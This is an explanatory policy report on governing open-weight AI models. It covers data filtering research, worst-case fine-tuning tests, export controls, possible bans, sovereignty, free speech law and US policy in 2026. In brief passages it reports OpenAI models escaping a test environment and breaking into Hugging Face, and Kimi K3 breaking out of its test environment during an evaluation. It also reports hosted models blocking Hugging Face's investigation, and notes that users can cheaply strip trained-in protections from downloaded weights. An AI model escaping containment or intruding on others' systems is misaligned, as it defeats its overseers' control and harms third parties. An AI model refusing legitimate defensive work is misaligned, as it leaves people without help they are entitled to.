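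## What can be restricted when weights are published

Most controls on a closed model run on its developer's servers, so the developer gives them up when it publishes the weights. The most important decisions therefore come before release: what to leave out of the training data, how to test the model, when to publish, and which version. After release, governments can still pressure the companies that host the model or supply its developer, but people disagree about whether that would reduce misuse or only move it elsewhere.

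### Open and closed models compared

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model from everyone at once | Nobody can delete the copies people have downloaded |
| Monitoring | The developer can log and review requests | Private users leave no record with the developer; a hosting company can monitor only its own customers |
| Correction | A repair on the servers reaches every user | The developer can publish a repaired version, but users can keep the old one |
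| Refusal by identity | The developer can exclude people, companies or countries | Anyone can download the weights, and licence terms are hard to enforce |
| Outside scrutiny | Researchers need the developer's permission to study the model without its filters | Anyone can examine and test the weights, though the training data may be secret |
| Dependence on a supplier | The developer or its government can cut customers off | Users keep what they have but rely on the developer for better versions |

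People who download a model can cheaply remove the protections its developer trained into it. A licence can forbid this or particular uses, but the developer usually can't see who is breaking it. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited military use.

Some monitoring is still possible after weights are published, because many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handle close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. All of that traffic goes through some company's servers. But someone planning an attack can avoid hosts if the model is small enough to run at home.

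The lack of filters also helps defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the hosted models Hugging Face tried to use in its investigation blocked the work. The company finished its analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own systems.

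Dependence on a supplier became a diplomatic issue the same summer. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, President Macron of France warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at a G7 summit lunch in June about what would happen if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. The US government had restricted two Anthropic models by letter shortly before. A French bank running a downloaded model would keep it through such a cutoff, but would still need chips, and a new model within a year or so.

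### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned. Filtering the training data is meant to stop the model from learning that information, which leaves less for a later user to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first searched the text for terms associated with biological threats and removed the documents they flagged. In one version, a second AI system checked the flagged documents to keep more of the harmless biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. The researchers found no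 loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

They then tried to undo the filtering by training the models further on as many as 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with protections added at the end. That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A state laboratory could collect more text and train for longer, so filtering makes the knowledge harder, but not impossible, to restore.

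The filtered models had not memorised the dangerous information but could still use it when it was supplied, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find, especially now that many people connect their models to the web. It is also uncertain how well the result applies to models a hundred times larger, which may be able to work out some missing facts from related ordinary science.

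Other experiments have had more modest results. In August 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that filtering had cut a model's score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by 33%, measured relative to guessing. The score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and guessing would give 25%:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

A third of the model's advantage over guessing disappeared, but the drop was only 2.9 percentage points. The two groups used different models, filters and questions, so the gap between their results doesn't show which filter was better.

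Excluding training data may work less well for specialised biological models. The training data for the Evo genome models left out viruses that infect people, but Black and colleagues (2025) found that further training restored some of Evo 2's ability to make predictions about such viruses. Predicting a virus's properties is far from making the virus, but the result is a reason not to treat a developer's list of excluded data as proof that a model lacks an ability.

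Filtering training data is probably also less suited to cybersecurity than to biology. A model learns to find flaws in software largely by learning how software works. A company can remove manuals on malicious code, but removing everything useful to an attacker would also make the model poor at programming.

### Testing the model an attacker could make

An ordinary safety test of a closed model can include its filters, since customers can't use the model without them. For an open-weight model, the version to test is the most dangerous one that a capable user could produce after downloading it.

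Before OpenAI published its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes this work. For biology, OpenAI trained the models on tasks related to creating biological threats and let them browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained them on hacking exercises in which they could run code. OpenAI wanted to imitate a skilled, well-funded attacker, so that later misuse would be unlikely to exceed what it had already seen.

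The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, it may have slightly increased the capabilities available in biology, but it was not substantially better than the best of them. OpenAI cited these findings in its decision to publish.

The comparison with o3 set a limit that did not depend on what other companies had released, and the comparison with open models measured marginal risk. That limit would now rule out publishing the weights of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates above it in both areas.

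A better training method discovered in 2028 will also work on weights published in 2025, and the developer will have no way to respond. "Worst case" therefore means the worst that one team could achieve by its deadline. The test is also expensive. OpenAI could use its own training systems and specialists, but a university or a small company would have to pay for them or do without.

Most countries do not require developers to run such tests. *Beyond the Binary* criticizes Meta for publishing its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. It adds that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. The EU does require testing of open models above its compute threshold, and DeepSeek tests its models under its own policy.

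### Waiting, or publishing something weaker

A developer can offer a model through its own service before it publishes the weights. During that time it can still watch for misuse, repair faults and change its mind. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to National Law Review. Eleven days might be enough to notice that a model does something plainly dangerous, but it is much too short for hospitals and power companies to repair the software flaws the model could help an attacker find.

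How others use the delay matters at least as much as its length. Organisations that are not warned about flaws in their systems have no particular reason to fix them quickly. Z.ai gave organisations such warnings before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Security researchers have long followed a similar practice, telling a software maker about a flaw privately and giving it time to prepare a fix before describing the flaw publicly.

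A developer can also keep its strongest model closed and publish a smaller or older one. Researchers and small companies then get a model they can modify, and the world gains some experience with stronger models before anyone can download an equivalent. But this delay is short, and if a company waits a year to publish, a competitor may already have published something better. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) observes that the leading American laboratories do not publish even their old models, partly because they fear distillation.

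### Chinese releases in late 2026

Several Chinese developers became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg that new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users can't download the full version or alter it.

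Ding and Anderson link these changes to China's draft export controls of October. That is plausible, but Alibaba also has a commercial reason, since it makes more money from customers who have to use its servers. The reduction in offensive ability is hard to assess from outside. Ding and Anderson give no test scores and don't say whether the companies removed material from the training data or taught the finished models to refuse. If the companies only taught refusal, the protection will not last long in a model whose weights are public.

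Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach the point where "it's actually possible to do harm". Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing offensive material from training was a good but imperfect balance of cost and effectiveness.

There was already some evidence of harm. In October, researchers at the American security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This is better evidence than a test score because the victims were real, but it doesn't show how much the public weights contributed, since some of the hackers might have managed with another model or older tools. The number of countries is also a poor measure of how serious the attacks were.

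Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, had also worried testers. It broke out of its test environment during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, but did not then attack other companies' websites.

### Which controls remain after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that many users have to pass through and few companies control. American officials have considered controls at several of them in 2026, mostly aimed at Chinese developers.

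Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would require suppliers to get licences to send it American goods and technology. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Trump administration weighed this step along with an order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The listing could make Moonshot's next model slower or more expensive to train, but it would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 already in circulation.

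Controls on hosts would cover models that already exist, at least those too large to run at home. A host can check its customers, look for signs of an attack and close accounts, which restores some of the control the developer gave up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also suggests that policymakers look to the firms that provide access to models. But a rule for American hosts would not apply to a server in another country.

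A general licensing rule for downloads would be broader. Just Security objects that export controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. The objection is correct about public downloads, though a developer could still give the weights to vetted researchers.

### Could a ban work?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. Whether it could depends heavily on what the ban covers. A government can easily forbid its own departments to use a model, and it can forbid large cloud companies to host one because it knows who they are. Enforcing a ban on possessing the weights would require it to find files on private computers.

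Officials would also have to decide which files the ban covered. The Atlantic Council raises the cases of a Chinese model improved by an American start-up and a modified version hosted in Europe. Once developers have trained a Chinese model further and merged it with others, people may disagree about whether it is still Chinese. A test based on a model's abilities would avoid that dispute but bring back all the problems of measuring those abilities.

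A ban would also stop most banks and software companies, which have lawyers and care about their reputations, but criminals already break more serious laws and could get the files from abroad. The people most affected would therefore include many of those least likely to cause harm. In July 2026, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey of Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products.

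Even after a model's weights are published, a ban that removed it from well-known websites and hosting services would deter some would-be attackers, since many are lazy or unskilled. A ban before publication would achieve much more. But a government can prevent publication only by companies under its jurisdiction, and most of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

### Moving demand out of sight

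Gomes objects that restriction pushes users out of regulators' sight, but this applies mainly when a government offers no alternative to what it restricts. If the government also subsidises access to monitored cloud services, he expects more people to stay where auditors can see them.

Part of his evidence is a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That shows how readily people ignore a workplace rule when the tool is useful and easy to access. It is weaker evidence about open weights, because employees who use prohibited chatbots are probably using closed services.

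He is more persuasive about countries with little hardware. He cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these chips, and the rest of the world had 52. A ministry in a country without such a region can run a small open-weight model on ordinary servers or send its data abroad. Restricting downloads would leave it only the option of sending its data abroad.

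The argument applies less well to attackers. Someone using an open-weight model to write malicious code would not have used a monitored service anyway, so a restriction would not make that person harder to monitor. Gomes accepts that some users would evade oversight even with good alternatives, but he is mainly concerned with everyone else. A policy aimed at proliferation has to focus most on the users who would evade oversight.

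### Sovereignty

Open weights give many governments some protection against decisions made in Washington or Beijing. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, considers what fewer open releases would mean for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to use AI without another country's permission.

Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users abroad after the American letter of June 2026, even though the government reversed its decision on Fable 5. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the US defence contractor Palantir advised customers to use open-weight models to control their own fate. Both companies had a commercial interest in making this argument, but they evidently expected it to persuade buyers.

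Open weights provide only part of this independence. National Law Review points out that Chinese models also have switches, controlled from Beijing, and that a company with American export obligations can create legal problems for itself by using them. Rogin and Frankel describe American fears that Beijing could gain influence over technical standards and over the political assumptions built into software used by hospitals, banks and armies. Users can examine downloaded weights for such assumptions, which they can't do with a closed foreign service, but few hospitals have anyone able to do it.

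### Paying for safer open models

Some proposals would have the United States publish more models, with conditions attached. The leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft, distillation and other security threats. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes that any laboratory using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

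Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular, and might rely less on Qwen or DeepSeek. The evaluation would also come before publication, when it can still change the outcome. But a release schedule and a safety test conflict. Evaluators will be under pressure to pass a model if everyone expects a release each spring, and if they keep failing the models, the public gets nothing in return for weaker competition law. Companies could also decline the safe harbour and publish nothing.

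In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes using public money instead. The government would promise to spend tens of billions of dollars on open-weight models that met set performance and safety standards, and would prefer American open-weight models in some of its own purchases. Closed developers could sell other American companies the right to distil their models.

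Hedlin thinks an agreement with China would be easier if the United States also published frontier models, because both countries would be limiting models of their own. If only China published them, an American safety proposal would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor. He compares sharing safety methods to the help with nuclear safety that the United States gave the Soviet Union and later Russia. That comparison assumes there are effective methods to share. Hedlin wants protections that users can't easily remove, and the best published candidate so far is data filtering, despite its limits.

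An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between banning open models, which it calls a terrible idea, and the industry's campaign against restrictions. It argues that open-model developers should still have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. This would treat them much like other manufacturers, who must make a product reasonably safe before they sell it and lose control of it. The hard part is deciding what risk is acceptable for a product that its maker can never recall.

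### Free speech

In the United States, a rule against publishing weights could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The paper's main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that software could be a form of speech. On Mark and Scher's reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the form of a program meant for a machine rather than a human reader. Weights resemble object code because nobody can read them and learn what the developer thinks.

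The case left no binding precedent, and the comparison is debatable. Publishing weights so that other scientists can study them is a kind of communication, even if it takes a computer to make sense of the file. If weights did count as speech, a ban on Chinese weights would raise a further problem. In a 1965 case about a magazine from Peking, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive foreign communist publications.

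Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases if it has proper procedures. They expect secrecy rules for AI research to face a much stricter test. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, as it tried to do with the hydrogen-bomb article in *The Progressive*.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The Supreme Court has described such protections for film censorship, where the censorship board must decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and a court must be able to rule promptly. A short deadline for licensing models could conflict with careful testing, since a worst-case study may take weeks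 of training to produce a result.

Mark and Scher see administrative law as the larger obstacle. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance, so an agency would probably need a new statute before it could license releases. Even with a new statute, the usual process for writing rules may be too slow for models that are out of date within a year.

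### Where US policy stands

The Trump administration initially favoured open weights. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, contrasted its approach with the previous year's debate about a ban. He wrote that America needed to offer the best open models for others to build on, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

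Kimi K3 tested that position the following summer. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account of what followed. Officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta argued against them. The administration then turned to making American models more competitive. A former Commerce Department official called the dispute a "cage fight" and said it was mostly about money and market power.

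Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to those models. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show which side is right.

The White House's voluntary testing framework excludes open models. Officials told AI companies on 4 August 2026 that the exclusion covers Chinese open models, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua, citing American press reports, said that models exempt at first might later need a review if their abilities increased sharply. The decision was a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models.

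Leaving out Chinese models makes practical sense, because a voluntary American programme can't require Moonshot to submit anything. The government can also download a Chinese model once it is public and test it without asking, as the Commerce Department's testing office did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The exemption is harder to justify for American open-weight models. Testing a model 30 days before release is more valuable if its weights will be open, because the developer can still correct or withdraw a closed model after release.

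Later signals were mixed. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 20 August that open-weight AI was missing from the White House's list of 15 technologies critical to national security. By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a narrower response built on government purchasing bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors. The Energy Department has meanwhile started the Genesis Open Models Initiative to promote open-weight models. American companies can therefore still publish their weights without a federal licence, and can still download and run Kimi K3.
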